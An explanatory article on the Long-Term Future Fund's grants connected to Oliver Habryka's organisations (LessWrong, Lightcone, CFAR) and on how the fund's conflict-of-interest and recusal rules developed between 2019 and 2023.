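# The Long-Term Future Fund, LessWrong and Lightcone: grants and conflicts of interest

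## The fund, Habryka's organisations and the recorded grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a donor-financed fund that made grants to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In its last years most of its money funded work on the dangers of AI, and it closed in August 2026. A committee of fund managers assessed and voted on applications. Oliver Habryka was one of those managers from 2018. He also ran LessWrong 2.0, a discussion website on rationality and AI, and later Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates the site. Both rely on donations, so Habryka was raising money in the same small field where he helped give it away. This raises the question of whether his own organisations received the fund's money, and under what safeguards.

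The public record, which has gaps, shows no LTFF grant naming LessWrong or Lightcone as its recipient. Three other grants could be mistaken for one. Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that housed LessWrong administratively. The third went to Lightcone itself, but from a different fund run by the same organisation. The $150,000 grant to CFAR in spring 2019 deserves the closest reading because Habryka wrote the case for it.

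### Habryka's roles on both sides

The LTFF was part of EA Funds, an organisation named after effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Donors choose among EA Funds' funds, and each fund's managers choose the grantees. Another of these funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), supports community projects and services and has its own managers. EA Funds is now part of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Formally, the LTFF's managers only recommended grants, and CEA ran legal checks on them and had to approve them.

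CEA sometimes rejected grants that the fund's managers recommended. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes a round in which the managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. CEA rejected one because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, then rejected a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded another before CEA had decided on it. The fund paid the remaining 21, worth $875,150. Neither of the other two was dropped because of a manager's ties to an applicant, so the round is evidence that CEA checked legality and scope, but it does not show how closely CEA checked for conflicts of interest.

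LessWrong existed before Habryka's version, "LessWrong 2.0", which relaunched the site in 2017. EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* credits Lightcone with both the relaunch and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research, although the team took the name Lightcone only later. Lightcone has also run shared offices and an event venue, Lighthaven. Habryka still speaks for the organisation and wrote *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025), the December 2025 appeal for its 2026 budget.

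Habryka joined the fund sometime between August and November 2018. Until that summer, Nick Beckstead alone decided the LTFF's grants. By September, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment and one of the fund's grantees, was calling Beckstead the fund's "departing administrator" in its newsletter (MIRI, 2018). *Long Term Future Fund November Grant Decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) lists the five members of the committee behind the round paid out at the end of November: Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Habryka.

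The committee's membership changed in the following years. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) introduced a new regular team with Asya Bergal as chair. Habryka again co-wrote a report that summer, *July 2021*, with Bergal and colleagues, and later co-wrote the report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023. He therefore helped to run the fund's grantmaking while leading LessWrong or Lightcone for nearly four and a half years, at least.

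### Searching the grant lists

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that its various funds recommended between 2017 and 2025. Readers can filter them by fund, date, grantee and size, or download them all as a spreadsheet. The Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, keeps a secondary copy that gives a total of 545 LTFF grants but lists only 200 of them. None of those 200 is to LessWrong or Lightcone. This is some evidence that the LTFF made no grants to either, but not proof, because the copy omits the other 345.

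The fund's payout reports, which explained the grants round by round, fill part of the gap for Habryka's first year. Neither organisation is among the 21 recipients of spring 2019 or the 13 grantees whom Habryka (2019) named in the contents list of the November 2019 report. Those 13 account for $386,000 of that round's $466,000, and two more grantees share the other $80,000.

Some LTFF grants went to people who write on LessWrong. In spring 2019, the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on AI alignment, and Habryka's reasons for recommending the grant included textbook reviews Turner had posted on the site. Such a grant may lead to better posts on LessWrong, but the money goes to the writer and not to the site. Counting it as funding for LessWrong would mean counting nearly any grant in the field.

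The fund also gave MIRI $50,000 in the same round. Habryka's write-up lists LessWrong among the projects MIRI had worked on over the years, but by 2019 LessWrong had its own team and raised its own money. Habryka based the case for MIRI on its research and staff.

### Why a grant to CFAR is not automatically a grant to LessWrong

CFAR is a charity best known for its workshops on reasoning skills. It was also LessWrong's fiscal sponsor, and later Lightcone's, until Lightcone could take donations itself. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that holds donations earmarked for a project without charitable status, pays the project's bills from them, and is legally responsible for how the project spends the money. This arrangement is ordinary in the field. When Lightcone later started its own grant programme, it arranged for an outside body, Hack Club Bank, to sponsor successful applicants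 who needed it.

If a donor gave CFAR money for LessWrong, a list of grants could name CFAR as the recipient, and a search for "LessWrong" might miss it. The search should therefore include CFAR's entries. However, a gift to CFAR with no project attached goes into CFAR's own budget, and LessWrong has no claim on it. Readers need the grant's stated purpose to tell which kind it was. If no purpose is stated, the recipient's name alone is not enough.

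### The 2018 grant to CFAR

The earlier of the two grants was for $174,021, with a payout date of 15 August 2018. According to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), Beckstead decided on it in a joint round for the LTFF and the EA Meta Fund. The LTFF's share of the round was about $917,000. More than half of that went to MIRI, and the rest went to CFAR, CEA and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2018) announced its grant as a one-time grant, along with a larger grant of $600,000 in unrestricted funds over two years from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

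This grant was made before Habryka's committee existed, and the table of grants lists CFAR as the recipient without mentioning LessWrong. The grant has no bearing on the LTFF's later practice. It is included here mainly because a list sorted by recipient puts it next to the 2019 grant, which could wrongly suggest that the two have the same history.

### The 2019 grant to CFAR

The second grant was an unrestricted donation of $150,000, in a round with a payout date of 21 March 2019. It was the largest of the round's 21 grants, at about 17% of the total and more than twice the size of the next largest. It was also larger than the new committee's entire first round, which totalled $95,500 for four grantees according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018).

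Habryka opened the write-up by disclosing that LessWrong was receiving operational support from CFAR, on terms that made Habryka "technically an employee of CFAR". Habryka compared this to the years when 80,000 Hours and Animal Charity Evaluators were part of CEA, and argued that the tie should not matter much. LessWrong operated as an entirely separate entity, with its own fundraising and hiring, and Habryka reported feeling no pressure to hold back criticism of CFAR as an organisation. However, Habryka worked in the same building as CFAR's offices and admitted to being slightly hesitant to speak harshly of particular people there, but judged the effect to be small.

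Habryka, who was on CFAR's payroll, made a less favourable case for it than one might expect. Habryka credited its introductory workshops with having spread good norms of discussion, made some participants much more effective, and drawn people into work on existential risk. But all of the founding staff had left, along with many other early employees. The remaining staff seemed to have little enthusiasm for the workshops, which Habryka considered one of CFAR's best routes to a large impact. CFAR also seemed to be struggling to attract strong people, and its teaching had drifted towards personal productivity and away from finding out what is true.

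The deciding factor was mostly urgency. CFAR had made mistakes over a community dispute panel it had set up, and it skipped its usual autumn fundraiser so that it could investigate them before asking for money. Habryka thought that was the right decision, but it left CFAR short of funds. Without a grant there was, by this account, a good chance that CFAR would have to lay off a significant portion of its staff. Its joint workshops with MIRI for programmers also counted in its favour. The $150,000 was meant to carry CFAR to the next grant round, by which time Habryka intended to have a firmer view of how much it should receive.

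In the same report, Habryka praised MIRI far more highly than CFAR, as one of the most competent teams in the field, but recommended only $50,000 for it, a third of CFAR's sum. The difference could reflect favouritism towards CFAR, which employed Habryka. Habryka's stated reason was that MIRI's finances were solid, so an extra dollar would do less there than at CFAR, which was in trouble. That fits the facts in the write-up, though favouritism could have produced the same two amounts. Habryka's candour about CFAR's weaknesses makes the stated reason more likely, since grants made as favours seldom come with such harsh criticism, but it cannot show what a manager with no connection to CFAR would have decided.

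CFAR could spend the unrestricted $150,000 on any of its charitable purposes, so the grant's terms allowed some of it to go to LessWrong. LessWrong's separate fundraising makes a direct transfer less likely, and no published source traces any of the money to the site. An indirect benefit is more plausible, because CFAR provided LessWrong with operational support and might have provided less after dismissing much of its staff. Habryka's project may therefore have had some stake in CFAR's survival even if it received none of the grant. This is an inference from the disclosed arrangement, and nobody has quantified the benefit.

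EA Funds described the round as a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion, and explained that the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up. It is unclear from the CFAR write-up whether Habryka voted on the grant or what the other four managers thought of it. A donor reading the report therefore learned about the tie and Habryka's assessment of it, but not whether anyone without the tie had made the same arguments. The obvious further safeguard would have been recusal, in which a conflicted manager withdraws from the decision.

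### The sister fund's grant and Lightcone's larger funders

The only recorded grant from EA Funds to Lightcone by name is one of $250,000, dated October 2024. The Longterm Wiki's copy of the database lists it under the EAIF, so that fund's managers made the decision, not the LTFF's committee. This secondary copy is the only source for the figure, which makes it the least well attested of the grants here. The grant is easy to mistake for an LTFF grant because both funds belonged to EA Funds and shared many ideas about what was worth funding.

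Lightcone's main institutional money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, rather than the fund. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years for general support, which its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes as covering work such as the Lightcone offices and the LessWrong forum. A further $2.96 million over two years followed. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) divides this into $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

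| Date | Funder | Legal recipient | Amount | Habryka's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | LTFF | CFAR | $174,021 | Not yet a fund manager |
| March 2019 | LTFF | CFAR | $150,000 | Fund manager, wrote the case, disclosed the tie |
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Lightcone | $4,500,000 | Head of the recipient |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Lightcone | $2,960,000 | Head of the recipient |
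| October 2024 | EAIF | Lightcone | $250,000 | Head of the recipient |

Open Philanthropy's two commitments total $7.46 million, about thirty times the EAIF grant. It would be wrong to count the two CFAR grants entirely as money for LessWrong, but even then, they and the EAIF's $250,000 would total $574,021, under 8% of what Open Philanthropy gave. By 2022, then, Lightcone had little need for LTFF funding. The comparison is weaker for 2019, years before those commitments, when a smaller team depended on CFAR for its operations. A grant can also involve a conflict of interest even if it is a small part of the recipient's budget.

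The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported Lightcone. One of its main donors is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn through that fund in 2021. Tallinn was also the primary funder of the first round of Lightcone's own grant programme, which was open to individuals, nonprofits and projects without a charitable sponsor, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. The announcement cites more than five years of grantmaking at both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as experience for running the programme. Tallinn and some of the same people were therefore involved in more than one of these funding sources, but Tallinn's payments to Lightcone were not LTFF grants, and money that Lightcone passed on to applicants was not income for LessWrong.

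### What the public lists leave out

The largest known omission dates from the period when Habryka was both a fund manager and the head of Lightcone. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million of that (about 12%), had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which its policy allowed.

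Those 52 grants could in principle include one to LessWrong or Lightcone, but no source suggests that they do. The average is about $27,000, which looks more like support for individuals than for an organisation with millions from Open Philanthropy, though an average can hide one large grant among many small ones. Because of the omission, people outside the fund can't be certain that it never funded either organisation, but the omission isn't evidence that it did.

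A search of the fund's grants would also miss referrals, which can help an applicant get money without an LTFF grant. The managers sometimes passed an application to another funder instead of paying for it themselves. They referred two grants worth $120,000 in the period that EA Funds covered in May 2021, and two worth $501,000 in the period to April 2023. Nothing connects these four cases with Habryka's organisations.

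The official database covers grants only up to 2025, but the Long-Term Future Fund continued until August 2026. Its managers then announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and that some of them would continue part-time grantmaking, partly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform Habryka had started that year.

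## How the fund's conflict rules worked and changed

When the LTFF made its 2019 grant to CFAR, it had only an informal procedure for conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie between a manager and an applicant that could bias the decision, or that an outsider could reasonably think might bias it. Between 2020 and 2022, CEA and EA Funds drafted written rules that did more to keep a conflicted manager out of the decision, but the last version did not require the fund to disclose the tie publicly.

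To compare the versions of the rules, suppose that Lightcone applies to the LTFF while Habryka is one of the fund's managers. He would have a clear conflict of interest, because he runs Lightcone and would help decide whether it gets the money. No source records such an application, and in 2019 it would have come from the LessWrong team.

### The informal procedure of 2019

In 2019, a forum user asked how the fund's managers handled conflicts of interest, and Habryka described the procedure. Each application had a row in a shared spreadsheet, where the managers entered votes and suggested amounts. A manager with a tie to the applicant explained it in a comment on that row, or a colleague who suspected a tie could raise it there instead. The other managers then decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. Up to that point, the others had always agreed with the manager's own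 judgement.

Any manager could also veto any grant. Habryka was therefore confident that the fund would not make a grant if one manager thought another had a strong conflict of interest and no independent evidence supported the grant. If the conflicted manager's vote had affected the result, the public write-up described that manager's relationship with the grantee. Sometimes a manager with weaker ties to the grantee added a second assessment, as Habryka did for one grantee whom Alex Zhu had recommended despite some degree of conflict of interest.

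Few ties to an applicant led a manager to withdraw. Habryka expected a manager to withdraw if the applicant was a current or former romantic partner, but thought the question had never come up. One manager had started dating an applicant, but only after the votes were final. If a manager shared a home with the applicant, the committee usually asked for outside opinions before making the grant. Managers flagged old friendships and past work with the applicant, and the write-up mentioned them. They also flagged personal quarrels, but the write-up usually left these out.

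Habryka's list did not include a manager's own employer, so it is unclear how the committee would have treated an application from Lightcone. Past work with an applicant usually led only to a flag, but running the applicant is a much more serious conflict. Habryka would have left a comment about it, and the other four would have ruled on it. They had a record of accepting each manager's self-assessment, so Habryka's view would probably have settled the matter unless a colleague used the veto. Donors were sure to hear about the conflict only if Habryka had voted and the vote had affected the outcome.

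### CEA's draft on a manager's own organisation

CEA was already drafting a stricter general policy for its funds. Part of it became public in February 2020 through Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020), which presented a separate draft for the LTFF and invited comments. Larks, a forum user, noticed that the LTFF's draft had no rule for managers who worked for an applicant or received money from it. Larks assumed such a rule would mainly affect Habryka, because of CFAR. Habryka replied the next day that CEA's general policy "covers basically that whole space", and quoted the relevant passages.

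Under those passages, an organisation counted as a manager's "own organization" if the manager:

- worked or volunteered there, or had worked there in the previous 12 months;
- reasonably expected to work there in the foreseeable future;
- sat on its board or had a similar advisory role;
- had a substantial financial interest in it; or
- had a close relative or intimate partner who worked there.

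A manager could not propose a grant to such an organisation. If another manager proposed one, the conflicted manager had to stay out of the decision and could not argue for the grant, but could still provide neutral information, typically in answer to colleagues' questions. The one exception to recusal was that managers could argue against a grant to their own organisation.

Under these rules, another manager would clearly have had to take up Lightcone's application. Habryka could have supplied facts about Lightcone's budget or plans, but could not have voted for the grant or recommended it. The only opinion Habryka could have argued for was that Lightcone should not get the money. This exception is sensible because favouritism is an unlikely motive for opposing a grant to one's own employer. The 12-month rule also meant that a manager could not avoid the conflict by resigning from the employer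 shortly before a round.

### The LTFF's own draft of February 2020

CEA's policy mainly covered jobs and money. Habryka had worked with CEA staff and the other LTFF managers to draft a supplement for the fund, which mostly covered personal ties. The managers expected to make many of their grants to people they already had a relationship with, so they decided that few ties should require recusal. To compensate, they planned to be open about the ties that didn't.

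The draft had three levels. At the lowest level, a manager told the other managers about the tie. At the middle level, the fund also described the tie publicly when it recommended the grant. At the highest level, the manager could not vote on the grant, or the fund could not make it.

A close family tie to an applicant was grounds for recusal, as was a romantic or sexual relationship that was current or had ended within the past year. Three other ties required only public disclosure, if the manager still took part and the grant went ahead: a substantial relationship that had ended more than a year ago (the suggested test of "substantial" was "more than three dates"), sharing a home with the applicant, and having a very close friend or a partner who worked for the applicant or depended on the applicant for money.

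The draft also required disclosure of close friendships, but not ordinary ones. Its rough measure of a close friendship was four hours a month spent together over the past year, alone or in a small group. Joint work had to be disclosed if the project had at least $10,000 at stake or involved more than 50 hours of a manager's time. None of these relationships required recusal.

The two drafts conflicted on one point, which was what to do when a manager's partner worked for an applicant. CEA's draft counted the applicant as the manager's "own organization" and required recusal, while the LTFF's draft required only disclosure. The LTFF's rules were meant to add to CEA's, so the stricter rule should presumably have applied, but this was not clear from the text.

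An addendum listed other, non-binding reasons to disclose a tie. It advised managers to be more willing to do so if the applicant worked for an organisation that competed with one of their own projects. The draft's examples were two forecasting platforms competing for the same users and two nonprofits competing for the same donors. This guards against a manager turning down a rival, the reverse of the Lightcone case. In Habryka's case, the clearest example would be another discussion site for AI researchers. Read broadly, the advice would cover nearly every charity working on AI risk, since most seek money from the same donors as Lightcone.

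If Lightcone itself had applied, CEA's draft alone would have excluded Habryka. The other managers had worked with Habryka on the LTFF, a joint project with far more than $10,000 at stake. Taken literally, the supplement's threshold for joint work would have required each of them to disclose a tie to the applicant's head, but they could all still have voted. Habryka's recusal would therefore have left the decision to Habryka's close colleagues, and donors might not have heard of the recusal, because the draft generally kept recusals private.

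In practice, the fund was even more reluctant to recuse managers over minor conflicts. Habryka said in the same discussion that if the only strong supporters of a grant had a possible weak conflict, the managers sought more references and other outside evidence. They usually still counted the conflicted manager's vote.

### The policy of January 2022

EA Funds became operationally separate from CEA in 2020. Jonas Vollmer, who became its executive director, had argued in the LTFF discussion that May for a fairly restrictive policy across all the funds. In March 2021, he told a forum user that EA Funds hoped to publish its policy soon. He eventually posted a "beta version" of the internal rules in a comment on the announcement of new fund managers. Kaufman's *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* (2023), a survey of which organisations had published their rules, dates the comment to 13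 January 2022.

This policy replaced the detailed categories with a general test. A conflict was any relationship that could significantly bias a manager's judgement or appear to do so, such as a romance, a close friendship, a shared home or a close working relationship. Managers reported their conflicts to the fund's chair, and the chair reported their own to the executive director. Neither had to say what kind of relationship it was.

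By default, the manager then stayed out of the discussion and the vote, and gave up access to the document where colleagues evaluated the application, so that those colleagues could speak freely. Managers normally voted in Airtable, an online database. For unusually close ties, such as a partner or best friend, they voted in the evaluation document, which the recused manager could not open.

Under the 2022 policy, recused managers could still offer information or an opinion, as an outside referee might. CEA's draft was stricter, at least about managers' own organisations. It would have let Habryka tell colleagues how many people used LessWrong, but not that Lightcone deserved a grant.

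If recusals left a fund unable to judge an application, the fund would consider passing the application to another good grantmaker. If that was also difficult, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to a much worse evaluation or none at all. The chair and the executive director first had to discuss the case and consider further precautions. The policy gave the example of a technical AI safety project whose applicant lived with the only fund manager who knew the research area, while other grantmakers who could evaluate it were too busy or had poor judgement.

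The policy also had penalties, which neither the LTFF's draft nor the quoted parts of CEA's contained. These ranged from advising the manager to be more careful to removing them and, in severe cases, returning the grant money. The funds did not have to mention conflicts or recusals in their public reports, though managers could choose to.

By default, Habryka would report his tie to Lightcone and leave the decision on its application to others. But the policy also counted close working relationships as conflicts, and the other LTFF managers worked with Habryka, so a strict reading could exclude all of them and send the application to another funder. The EAIF's 2024 grant to Lightcone would fit that outcome, but no source shows that the LTFF referred Lightcone there. The exception for scarce expertise would be hard to invoke for LessWrong because many people in the field use the site.

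Managers had some latitude in applying the policy. Linchuan Zhang, who joined the LTFF in early 2022, at first withdrew over even small conflicts but later became less strict. Vollmer's successor thought Zhang's approach fit the policy, and added that EA Funds often advised managers to proceed as usual or to join the discussion without voting. The last column of the table combines the written policy with Zhang's account.

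| Tie to the applicant | 2019 practice | February 2020 drafts | 2022 policy and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager works for the applicant | Not listed | Recusal | Recusal very likely |
| Current romantic partner | Withdrawal expected | Recusal | Recusal |
| Shared home | Flag, outside opinions | Public disclosure | Recusal very likely |
| Close friend | Flag, mention in write-up | Disclosure | Recusal probable |
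| Past joint work | Flag, mention in write-up | Disclosure above a threshold | Disclosure to the chair, usually no recusal |

### Which rules took effect

No source shows that the LTFF formally adopted its 2020 draft. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka expected at least one more round of editing before the fund linked to the policy from its own page. Wise's *COI policies for grantmakers* (November 2023), a collection of example policies, still listed the LTFF's text as a draft, separately from an "EA Funds policy".

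It is less clear what happened to CEA's general policy. Habryka warned in February 2020 that it was not yet fully approved and still had incomplete sentences. At least one of its ideas seems to have remained in use. EA Funds' undated help page *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* says that managers with close ties to a possible recipient must recuse themselves from advocating for the grant. This is close to CEA's wording, but the page is about the EAIF, not the LTFF.

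The 2022 text is the version most likely to have been in force, because EA Funds presented it as the rules its managers should follow for the time being. Later that year, Vollmer's successor described it as the most up-to-date version and still planned to publish a polished one. By February 2023, according to Kaufman, the EA Funds website mentioned a conflict policy repeatedly but did not link to it. It is unclear whether the "EA Funds policy" in Wise's list was the 2022 text or something newer. Zhang, at least, was still applying some such rule in September 2023. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Linch, calebp and colleagues, Zhang expected to withdraw from judging one group, if it ever applied, because of a small conflict.

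### The separation from Open Philanthropy

In 2023, EA Funds made changes to address a different kind of conflict, which arose from its links with Open Philanthropy, a major funder. Caleb Parikh, who by then led EA Funds, announced the changes on 2 August in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the LTFF's and EAIF's budgets and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. It also employed the chairs of both funds, Asya Bergal at the LTFF and Max Daniel at the EAIF. Claire Zabel, who supervised them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Parikh.

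Daniel stepped down as chair that day, and Bergal planned to follow in October. EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone working for Open Philanthropy chair a fund again, though Parikh did not treat this as a firm commitment. Another board member, from outside Open Philanthropy, would take over the meetings with Parikh.

Open Philanthropy also changed its funding. Instead of making a fixed grant, it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. Zabel said this was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy. Parikh expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month from other donors, or $360,000 with the match. On those figures, Open Philanthropy would still have supplied two thirds of the fund's income. The fund believed it could use $1 million a month well, so it faced a large shortfall.

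Parikh hoped the separation would make grantees more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and less dependent on a single funder. It would also help fund managers form their own views. Some managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's evaluator thought necessary.

Habryka's position did not change through these events, and in September 2023 Linch and colleagues still listed Habryka as both an LTFF manager and the head of Lightcone. But the separation affected who would have overseen a Lightcone application. Under the 2022 policy, Habryka would have reported the conflict to the LTFF's chair, and until Bergal left, the chair worked for Lightcone's largest funder.

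### How the later rules would have treated the CFAR grant

The CFAR grant of March 2019 came before both the 2020 drafts and the 2022 policy, so it could not have broken them. Applying them to the grant shows how much stricter they were about a manager's part in the decision.

CEA's draft would have changed Habryka's role the most. Habryka was "technically" a CFAR employee, and the draft made no exception for people whose employment was only administrative, so CFAR would have counted as Habryka's own organisation even though LessWrong operated independently. Habryka could not have proposed the grant, voted for it or written the public case for it. Habryka could still have given the committee much of the same information, but only by answering colleagues' questions neutrally. Another manager would have had to decide that CFAR's financial trouble justified the money, and presumably to explain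 why in public.

The LTFF's own draft would have added little, because Habryka had already disclosed the tie in the write-up. But the draft's addendum named CFAR workshops as an example of an intense shared experience that managers might need to disclose. Other managers could also have had to disclose this if they had attended workshops with CFAR's staff.

Under the 2022 policy, Habryka would by default have stayed out of the discussion and the vote, but he could still have advised the other managers that CFAR deserved support. He could have evaluated the grant himself only if the others could not judge CFAR properly and no other suitable grantmaker could easily take over. CFAR's urgent need for money might have made it harder to refer the application elsewhere, but nothing in the write-up suggests that Habryka was the only manager able to assess CFAR, a well-known charity.

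Habryka disclosed his connection to CFAR in his 2019 write-up, but under the 2022 policy the fund could have left it out if another manager had written the case for the grant.

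## The dispute over recusal and grants to insiders

Critics on the EA Forum, where the LTFF also posted its reports, complained much more about grants to people the managers already knew than about money for Habryka's own organisations. The complaints began with the 2019 grant rounds. After Habryka posted the draft conflict policy in February 2020, the argument shifted to whether managers with ties to an applicant should recuse themselves or only disclose the ties.

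### Complaints about the 2019 rounds

The fund received almost 100 applications for its April 2019 round. In the comments under his *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the forum version of that round's report, Habryka wrote that one common reason for rejection was that a plan seemed good but he could not assess the applicant without spending time he did not have. He thought this probably explained why the grants were skewed towards people the managers had dealt with before. A commenter found this understandable but unfortunate, and wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker or otherwise knowing one was "not a key part of getting a grant".

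Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up. Indirect connections mattered more, as he gave weight to referrals from people whose judgement he trusted and to good judgement in public discussions on the EA Forum or LessWrong. The economist Tyler Cowen, with whom Habryka had exchanged emails once, referred one applicant. An applicant could therefore get a grant without being a manager's friend, but those with neither a referral nor a public record were at a disadvantage.

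Another commenter argued that the fund should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet strangers, and suggested judging proposals without the applicants' names. Habryka estimated that vetting a stranger properly took five to ten extra hours of interviews and reference checks. He expected the average grant made without that work to do more harm than good. He put the extra work for the whole round at 250 to 500 hours within a month, for managers who had other jobs. The commenter did not think two people working full-time for a month was excessive for giving away nearly $1 million.

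The cost of this work would not have been a large obstacle. Another commenter calculated from Habryka's estimates that staff time cost about $85 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours would cost $42,500, less than 5% of the sum the managers recommended in the round. Habryka's stronger point was that few people had both a record of good judgement in this field and no full-time work elsewhere.

A shortage of time can favour insiders even if no manager wants to help a friend. Recusal does not solve that problem, and could make it worse if the recused manager is the only one who knows the applicant.

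Some critics objected to grants to friends. One commenter repeated the criticism that grantmakers should recuse themselves in such cases, but did not know which grant it referred to. The clearest example in that round was a grant to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house as Habryka. Habryka was also the grant's main supporter on the committee, and disclosed both facts as reasons for hesitation. He relied partly on a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, a researcher who knew Flexman's work but was not neutral, because he had asked for money to hire Flexman.

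### Criticism that named CFAR or LessWrong

Commenters also questioned the $150,000 grant to CFAR, but on its merits. One asked why, given Habryka's doubts, CFAR should receive a large unrestricted grant that would let it carry on as before. Habryka answered that outsiders seldom know an organisation well enough to set sensible conditions, and that conditions encourage it to do the minimum needed to meet them. Another commenter, who had read or skimmed more than 180 comments, listed four grants that had drawn repeated and unresolved concerns, and CFAR's was not among them.

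Habryka marked his disclosure that he was technically a CFAR employee as an edit, so he added it after first publishing the post, and early commenters may not have seen it.

The managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR that August, but the fund never paid it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) puts CFAR among applicants who had found other funding or changed their plans. A commenter on that round asked which useful ideas CFAR had produced and why it charged for workshops, again without mentioning Habryka's tie to CFAR.

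The complaint about LessWrong in the same discussion was that the fund supported too few of its writers. A commenter noticed that most individual researchers funded in the two rounds had little online presence, and wondered why the fund was not supporting people who wrote well about AI safety on the site. Another replied that bias against LessWrong users could not be the explanation, because Habryka probably had a strong bias towards them. Habryka said that few such writers had applied. The alleged bias concerned grants to writers, not to the site.

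Larks's February 2020 question about managers' employers came closest to raising Habryka's own conflict of interest, but Larks treated the gap as a possible oversight and accepted Habryka's answer. Nobody in these discussions accused Habryka of directing the fund's money to LessWrong. The name Lightcone was not yet in use.

### The case for recusal and Habryka's reply

On 6 February 2020, the day after Habryka posted the draft, the user willbradshaw called it too lax. Willbradshaw thought a manager should withdraw if the applicant was a close friend or an active collaborator, and should disclose even an ordinary friendship. Ozzie Gooen, for whom the fund had recommended a grant the year before, was surprised that the draft treated recusal as a last resort. Gooen suggested that the manager who knew the applicant could act as the contact while another manager decided, which would also make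 managers' friends worry less about being judged.

Habryka answered that for most grants only one or two managers knew enough to judge the project, and those managers were also the most likely to have a tie to the applicant. The managers worked part-time and could not spend more than an hour together on each grant. If the manager who understood a project recused themselves, the others would have to pass up a good grant or take that manager's word for it. Their votes would then mostly reflect trust in a colleague, which Habryka thought would make the fund less accountable. He preferred the fund's existing reliance on disclosure and outside references.

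The next day, anonymous 7 proposed that conflicted managers should give colleagues their analysis and recommendation but not vote. The others could vote anonymously or hold the final discussion in private to make disagreement easier. Vollmer argued similarly on 14 May that recused managers could still supply information, and that their colleagues would have to investigate the grant more thoroughly, which Habryka himself wanted. Vollmer considered this more reliable than Habryka's other safeguard, the veto, which depended on colleagues noticing the problem.

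Habryka replied that recusal had not worked this way in the cases he had seen. He said that recused managers stopped arguing for the grant, which made it much less likely to be made unless someone else had the expertise. A committee with hundreds of hours for discussion might be able to draw out what a recused manager knew, but the LTFF did not have that much time. He also thought that strict recusal would punish grantmakers and the projects they admired for getting to know each other.

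In the same reply, Habryka said that for most grants, one manager investigated and the others provided basic oversight. This supports his claim that recusal has serious drawbacks, but it weakens his objection to voting on trust, because the managers were already doing that for most grants. The arrangement also makes a conflict of interest more dangerous, since colleagues who have not studied an application are unlikely to notice if the investigator is biased.

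Larks took the opposite view, arguing that the policy would have achieved nothing if a manager with a large conflict effectively made the decision anyway. Larks wanted other managers to research the application themselves, and compared this with the US Supreme Court, where a judge who withdraws takes no part in the debate or the vote. But this would take time that Habryka said the managers lacked. How strict the rules could be therefore depended partly on how much the fund was willing to spend on assessing applications.

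The user Anonymous_Poster asked what would happen if several managers had to withdraw, and suggested appointing people with fewer ties to the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka said he was already the only manager living there. If friendship required recusal, he expected that very often only one manager could vote. That would be a serious practical problem, but it also means the managers' agreement was weaker evidence for a grant than it seemed, because several of them might be the applicant's friends.

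Ben Pace, another forum user, doubted that friendship makes fair judgement impossible. Pace pointed out that chief executives often live with or befriend their closest staff, and many still make sensible decisions about whom to move or fire. This shows that some people can judge their friends fairly, but it doesn't help a donor tell which grantmakers can. A company will probably lose money if its chief executive keeps promoting incompetent friends, but a charitable fund can make poor grants for years without any comparable warning.

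### Open Philanthropy and GiveWell as models

Habryka and Pace defended the draft by comparing it with other grantmakers' practices. Pace quoted an essay in which Open Philanthropy explained "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures in pursuit of a few very large successes. According to the essay, Open Philanthropy's staff were sometimes friends with the people best suited to receive grants, and avoiding such situations too strictly would have unacceptable drawbacks.

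Habryka's main example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. By his account, many people at Open Philanthropy had worked on the projects that grew into the centre, and some later joined its staff. They also knew the most about the grants, so he did not expect that they had recused themselves. He made a similar guess about GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff had friends at the charities it recommended. But he acknowledged not knowing either organisation's internal policies, so these examples are weak evidence of how they handled conflicts.

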